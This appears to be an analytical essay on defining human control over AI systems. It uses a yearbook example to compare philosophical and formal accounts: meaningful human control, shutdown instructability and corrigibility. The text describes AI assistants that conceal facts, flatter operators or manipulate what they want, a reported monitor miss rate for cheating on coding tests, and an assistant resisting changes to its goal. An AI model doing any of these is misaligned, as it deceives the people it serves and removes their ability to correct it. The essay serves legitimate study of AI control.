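An operator who looks only at the test results can't tell a cheat from a success, just as a cruise control with a faulty speedometer can't detect that the car is going too fast. She could ask another language model to read the record of what the first one did. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where she would have mistaken the other 35 to 58% for working code.

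## Systems that shape what their controllers want

An assistant can make sure its operator gets what she wants by changing either its own behavior or her wants. Suppose an adviser decides what he will do and then persuades his client to want it. If only her actual wants count, she controls him, just as the contented spectator seemed to control the weather, even though the adviser chose the action and shaped her wants to match.

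The free-choice reading of Dennett's definition correctly implies that the client doesn't control her adviser, since he would have done the same thing if she had wanted something else. A more obliging adviser is a harder case for this reading.

### Two plans for a yearbook

The operator has to decide how to produce a yearbook. Under plan P the assistant writes it, and under plan Q her staff do. The assistant can draw up either plan and always draws up the one she asks for. But it presents the plans in a way that always makes her want P, so she never asks for Q.

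On the free-choice reading, she controls which plan she gets, because she would get Q if she wanted it. The reachable set also contains both plans, since she would get whichever plan she requested. Shepherd's method of counting successes gives her a perfect score.

The result changes if we treat the operator and the assistant together as the controlled system. Her request then happens inside the system, and the system only ever produces plan P because she never requests Q. Both ways of drawing the boundary are valid, but we need to treat the assistant alone as the system to study what would happen if a request for Q arrived.

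Whether the assistant controls the operator depends on what else it could do. If its template simply lists the advantages of P first, it influences her. We could test for more than this by having a colleague argue for Q. If the assistant kept producing new arguments until she wanted P again, it would be holding her preference at a reference value. If it could make her want either plan, it would control the yearbook through her, much as the chair controlled the museum robot through the committee.

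An honest assistant might also leave her wanting P every time, so we need to compare three versions of the case:

- The *honest* assistant tells her everything relevant, including that someone will have to spend six weeks checking references under plan P. She wants P anyway, because her staff have no time to write.
- The *concealing* assistant doesn't mention the six weeks. If she knew about them, she would want Q.
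- The *flattering* assistant conceals nothing. But for months it has praised her whenever she handed over a piece of writing, and she has stopped caring whether her staff write anything themselves. Given what she now values, P suits her.

Under a good definition, she would have control with the honest assistant but not with the concealing one. The flattering assistant is harder to judge, but it seems to have taken away some of her control.

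### Earlier wants and informed wants

One remedy is to judge control by what she wanted before the interaction. If she wanted Q on Monday, talked to the assistant on Tuesday and got P, then by this standard she didn't get what she wanted. This is the right result for the concealing assistant but the wrong one for the honest assistant, because she asked for advice to improve on Monday's opinion. If she had no opinion on Monday, the remedy gives no result. And an assistant that ignored her request on Tuesday and gave her Q would count as under her control.

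We could instead count only the wants she would keep if she were fully informed. This handles the honest and concealing assistants correctly. With the flattering assistant, she already knows all the facts about the plans, so "fully informed" would also have to include knowing how she came to prefer P. She might then feel manipulated and change her mind, or she might not care. The more thoroughly the assistant has changed her, the less likely she is to care, so by this standard thorough manipulation would leave her with more control than clumsy manipulation.

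Her informed wants also can't replace what she asks for. An assistant might serve her well by refusing to draw up P because she would want Q if she knew more, but she wouldn't be controlling it. It is better to require both that she has the want and that she would still have it if she knew more.

### Reasons in place of wants

Another approach comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person present isn't enough, for instance if her only task is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which says that people have the control over an action that responsibility requires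 if the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. The second condition excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two necessary conditions for control of an autonomous system:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
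- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system.

Tracking depends on what would happen in other circumstances. In one example, a program correctly sorts photographs of wolves and huskies, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf, so it isn't tracking the difference between the animals.

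We can test the assistants in the same way. Suppose the staff unexpectedly had a free month, which would be a good reason to choose Q. The honest assistant would mention this and the operator would want Q. The concealing assistant would still leave her wanting P. So it doesn't matter that she always wants P as things are, if she would want Q when she had good reason to. (The definition speaks of moral reasons, but we can apply the same idea to practical ones.)

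Tracking is the best of the remedies so far, but it doesn't exclude every kind of manipulation. An assistant could flatter the operator into wanting whichever plan her own reasons favour. It would track her reasons perfectly, yet she would have little say in the choice. Fischer and Ravizza's second condition might exclude this, because her preference isn't really her own. But tracing, which replaces that condition, can place responsibility on someone else. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, but if someone had secretly drugged him, that person would be responsible. Similarly, responsibility for the flattery could trace back to a designer who knew what it would do.

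Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and that it needn't always track its operator's reasons if it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. A system can therefore meet their definition without this operator being in control. That fits the definition's purpose, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes as avoiding situations where no moral agent is responsible. This purpose requires someone to be responsible for the yearbook, though not necessarily the operator.

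*Meaningful human control* (2021) proposes more practical requirements, which it presents as necessary but not sufficient. One is that the people and the AI have compatible representations of the situation. The concealing assistant fails this requirement because the operator doesn't know about the six weeks. Another requirement is that the people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system.

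The operator approves the plan in all three versions of the case, so rules that only require human approval could miss the differences between them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that requirements for human oversight may write vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into regulation.

### Powers that she keeps

*Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) defines meaningful human control by five requirements: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. In the yearbook case, the operator would need to be able to understand the assistant, change its goal, limit what it may do, reverse its decisions and switch it off.

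The concealing assistant probably fails the first requirement. The flattering assistant could meet all five, because the operator could switch it off if she wanted to, though she never does want to. The list works like the free-choice reading, except that it requires five particular abilities instead of the ability to reach every state in the normal range. It therefore has the same weakness when the system shapes what the operator wants.

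Still, the five powers are powers over the system that shapes what she wants. If a colleague who had never used the assistant also had them, he could examine it and change its goal even though she saw no reason to. The powers therefore seem to protect people better when the person exposed to the system's advice isn't the only one who has them.

Such powers can matter even if nobody needs to use them. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does, as a kind owner still dominates a pet. By this standard, the assistant that flatters the operator into the better plan still dominates her if it could flatter her into the worse one and nobody could stop it. Pettit's remedy is to ensure that people can contest decisions effectively.

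It also matters whether people consent to having their wants shaped. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales discusses a basketball coach whose power over a team doesn't disempower the players, because they agree to it and it serves their interests. Similarly, someone might ask an assistant to nag her until she wants to exercise. But she has to agree before the nagging starts and be able to withdraw later, because otherwise the assistant could produce her consent as well as her desire to exercise.

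Aguirre argues that people could not keep all five powers over a superintelligent AI on the current path. He compares their position to that of a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of his company. If he sleeps for eight hours, the company has 400 hours to act, or ten 40-hour weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) finds the analogy persuasive and describes how a well-meaning company would develop ways to work around its boss. The boss might keep every formal power while other people prepared all the options he chose from.

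The executive could forbid important decisions while he slept, though this would slow the company down. Aguirre replies that competition and economic pressure push people to delegate. He also allows that developing formally verified systems slowly and carefully might, in theory, produce a controllable superintelligence. His conclusion therefore depends on predictions about technology and incentives, as well as on the definition of control.

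The forum post *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* claims that a superintelligence could manipulate people so well that their choices would be predetermined. It also claims that the superintelligence could bring about any outcome it wanted, which would amount to controlling people's choices rather than only predicting them. Like Aguirre's conclusion, these claims are predictions about technology.

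### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives formal definitions for a simpler case, in which a person only has to decide whether to shut a system down. Its example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate the user. She then asks it to shut down (*H* = 0) or continue (*H* = 1), and it chooses whether to obey. *S* = 0 means it has shut down, and *U* is the value of the result to her, where 0 is neutral.

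They define three conditions:

- *Obedience*: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The system would certainly shut down if she asked, even if she never will.
- *Vigilance*: she asks it to shut down whenever, given what she can observe, continuing has a lower expected value for her than shutting down.
- *Caution*: E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would leave her no worse off than neutral on average, so it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

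A system is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that the expected value of *U* is then at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the system to stop and it does, so the result is on average at least as good as always shutting down. Caution guarantees that always shutting down has an expected value of at least 0.

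*Shutdown alignment*, by contrast, requires the system to shut down whenever that would be better for the user, whether or not she asks. Together with caution, this also guarantees an expected value of at least 0. But in one of the paper's examples, a shutdown-aligned chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what she says. She plainly doesn't control it, even though it serves her well because it has inferred what she values and shuts down when it should.

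Carey and Everitt tell such cases apart by considering what would happen if the user changed her mind. A system is *non-obstructive* for a given set of changes in her values and behaviour if, after any of those changes, it would still leave her at least as well off as shutting down would. If she came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot that does the opposite would give her −1 and shutdown would give her 0, so the chatbot obstructs her. They prove that a system is non-obstructive for every change that preserves her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

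These definitions don't protect the operator from the flattering assistant. Suppose that, by the values she had before the flattery, P is worth 2 to her, Q is worth 5, and having no yearbook is worth 0. The assistant would shut down if she asked, but then she would have no yearbook. Since P is better than that, she can be vigilant without asking it to shut down. The assistant is therefore shutdown instructable, even though it has left her 3 worse off than she would have been with Q.

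Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows some manipulation, provided the system does enough good to make up for it. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The definition guarantees a minimum outcome, which depends on what people can do without the system. If the operator could organise Q herself, shutting the assistant down would be worth 5 to her, and a vigilant operator who knew this would shut it down.

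The definitions of vigilance and caution also depend on the person's true utility function. If the flattery has changed her values, we have to decide whether her true values are the old ones or the new ones. This dependence also limits the practical use of an algorithm that Carey and Everitt propose, which imposes the three conditions directly. As they point out, a designer who knew the user's utility function could simply build a system to maximise it.

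### The queen's dinner

Max Harms tries to formalise *corrigibility*, roughly, how open a system is to correction by the person it serves, called the principal. He bases it on the principal's power, by which he means how much her values shape the world through her actions.

In his example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time and each of the others 17.75% of the time, for an average value of 44.5. If her orders came from randomly chosen values instead, she would get each dish equally often, for an average of 13.3. Her power is the difference between the two averages, about 31.

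In general, let *v* be her values, *v*′ a randomly chosen set of values and *d* the result. Then

power = E[*v*(*d*) if she acts on *v*] − E[*v*(*d*) if she acts on *v*′].

Servants who always brought what she ordered would raise her power to about 57. But suppose they ignored her orders and worked out her favourite from her body language. She would always get pizza, yet her power would be zero, because her orders would make no difference. (In both terms of the formula, anyone who reads her body language sees *v*′, so only her orders can affect the result.)

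By the same calculation, the operator has no power over the yearbook if the concealing assistant would get her to ask for P no matter what she valued. She has some power with the honest assistant, because she would have asked for Q if she had cared more about her staff doing the writing. But she also has power with the flattering assistant, because she acts on her new values and gets what she asks for.

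Harms recognises that a system designed only to increase a person's power might completely reshape her values. He therefore multiplies the increase in power by a measure of how little the system has changed them:

corrigibility(*π*) = empowerment(*π*) × sim(P(*V* | *π*), P(*V* | *π*<sub>0</sub>)).

Here *π* is the system's policy, *π*<sub>0</sub> is the policy of doing nothing, and *V* is the person's values. Empowerment is how much *π* increases her expected power compared with *π*<sub>0</sub>. The function "sim" measures how similar her likely values are under the two policies, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

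This seems to give the right results for all three assistants. The honest assistant changes the operator's mind about the plans without changing what she ultimately values, so it keeps a high similarity score. The concealing assistant reduces her power, and the flattering assistant changes her values.

However, the formula counts every change in her values against the system, even one from an honest conversation about the history of philosophy. It can also stop the system from protecting her against other people's manipulation, because their influence would have changed her values if the system had done nothing. Harms says that the formula is certainly wrong and that nobody should base an advanced AI's training on it. He would rather train a system on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, though someone would still have to decide which examples counted as manipulation.

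The formal definitions rely on different assumptions about the person.

| Definition | What it guarantees | What it assumes about her |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | a result no worse than neutral on average, and a system that stops on request | she has true values, and she asks for shutdown whenever she should |
| Shutdown alignment with caution | a result no worse than neutral on average | she has true values that the system can act on |
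| Non-obstruction | a result at least as good as shutdown, even after the listed changes in her values | we can say how her behaviour would change with her values |
| Harms's corrigibility | nothing proven, but a high score means more power with little change in values | her actions express her values at least roughly |

A person who always asks for shutdown is vigilant, so vigilance doesn't require much competence. But she gets little use out of the system. To ask only when necessary, she needs to know more about what the system will do.

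### When the system has its own goals

If the assistant has a goal, or something that works like one, that goal affects how it responds to inputs and is therefore part of its state. We can then ask which goals the operator can give it by instruction, just as we asked which rooms the museum robot could reach.

Suppose the assistant has one of three goals: to describe the plans fairly, to get people to choose P, or to get people to choose P and never let anyone change that goal. The table shows what each instruction would do if the assistant accepted every instruction its goal allowed.

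| Present goal | Told to be fair | Told to promote P | Told to promote P permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | Promote P | Promote P permanently |
| Promote P | Fair | Promote P | Promote P permanently |
| Promote P permanently | Promote P permanently | Promote P permanently | Promote P permanently |

The permanent goal is like the Archive because no instruction gets the assistant out of it. This means the assistant's goals are not controllable from every starting state. Whichever goal it has, the assistant may still write either plan on request, so an operator who tested only whether she could get both plans wouldn't find the problem.

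The second row may also be too optimistic. An assistant that aims to get people to choose P will probably succeed less often if it accepts the instruction to be fair, so accepting it would work against the assistant's current goal. Carey and Everitt give this as a general reason why more capable systems might resist correction. Instrumental convergence could give the assistant another reason to resist, though Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

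The assistant could resist by refusing the instruction, by adopting the new goal and later changing it back, or by claiming to have a new goal while keeping the old one, like a robot whose display reads "Shop" while it is still in the Hall. It could also influence the operator so that she never gives the instruction. In that case, every entry in the table might be correct and the assistant might be perfectly obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense, but its goal would never change.

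To test for this last kind of resistance, researchers could randomly divide operators into two groups. One group would use the assistant for a month before deciding whether to change its goal, and the other would decide after reading an independent description of it. Suppose 5% of the first group changed the goal and 40% of the second did. This would show that using the assistant affected the decision, but it wouldn't show manipulation, because a month's experience might have taught people that the assistant was good. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with an assistant known to give worse advice. If people who had used it for a month were just as reluctant to change its goal, their decisions would not depend on the quality of the advice.

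Giving a system a good, permanent goal might not avoid the problem. Sparrow suggests that people could live freely alongside a superintelligence only if it were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and he points out that the system's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own. People would then be unable to correct that idea, because a permanent goal rules out the second of Aguirre's five powers.
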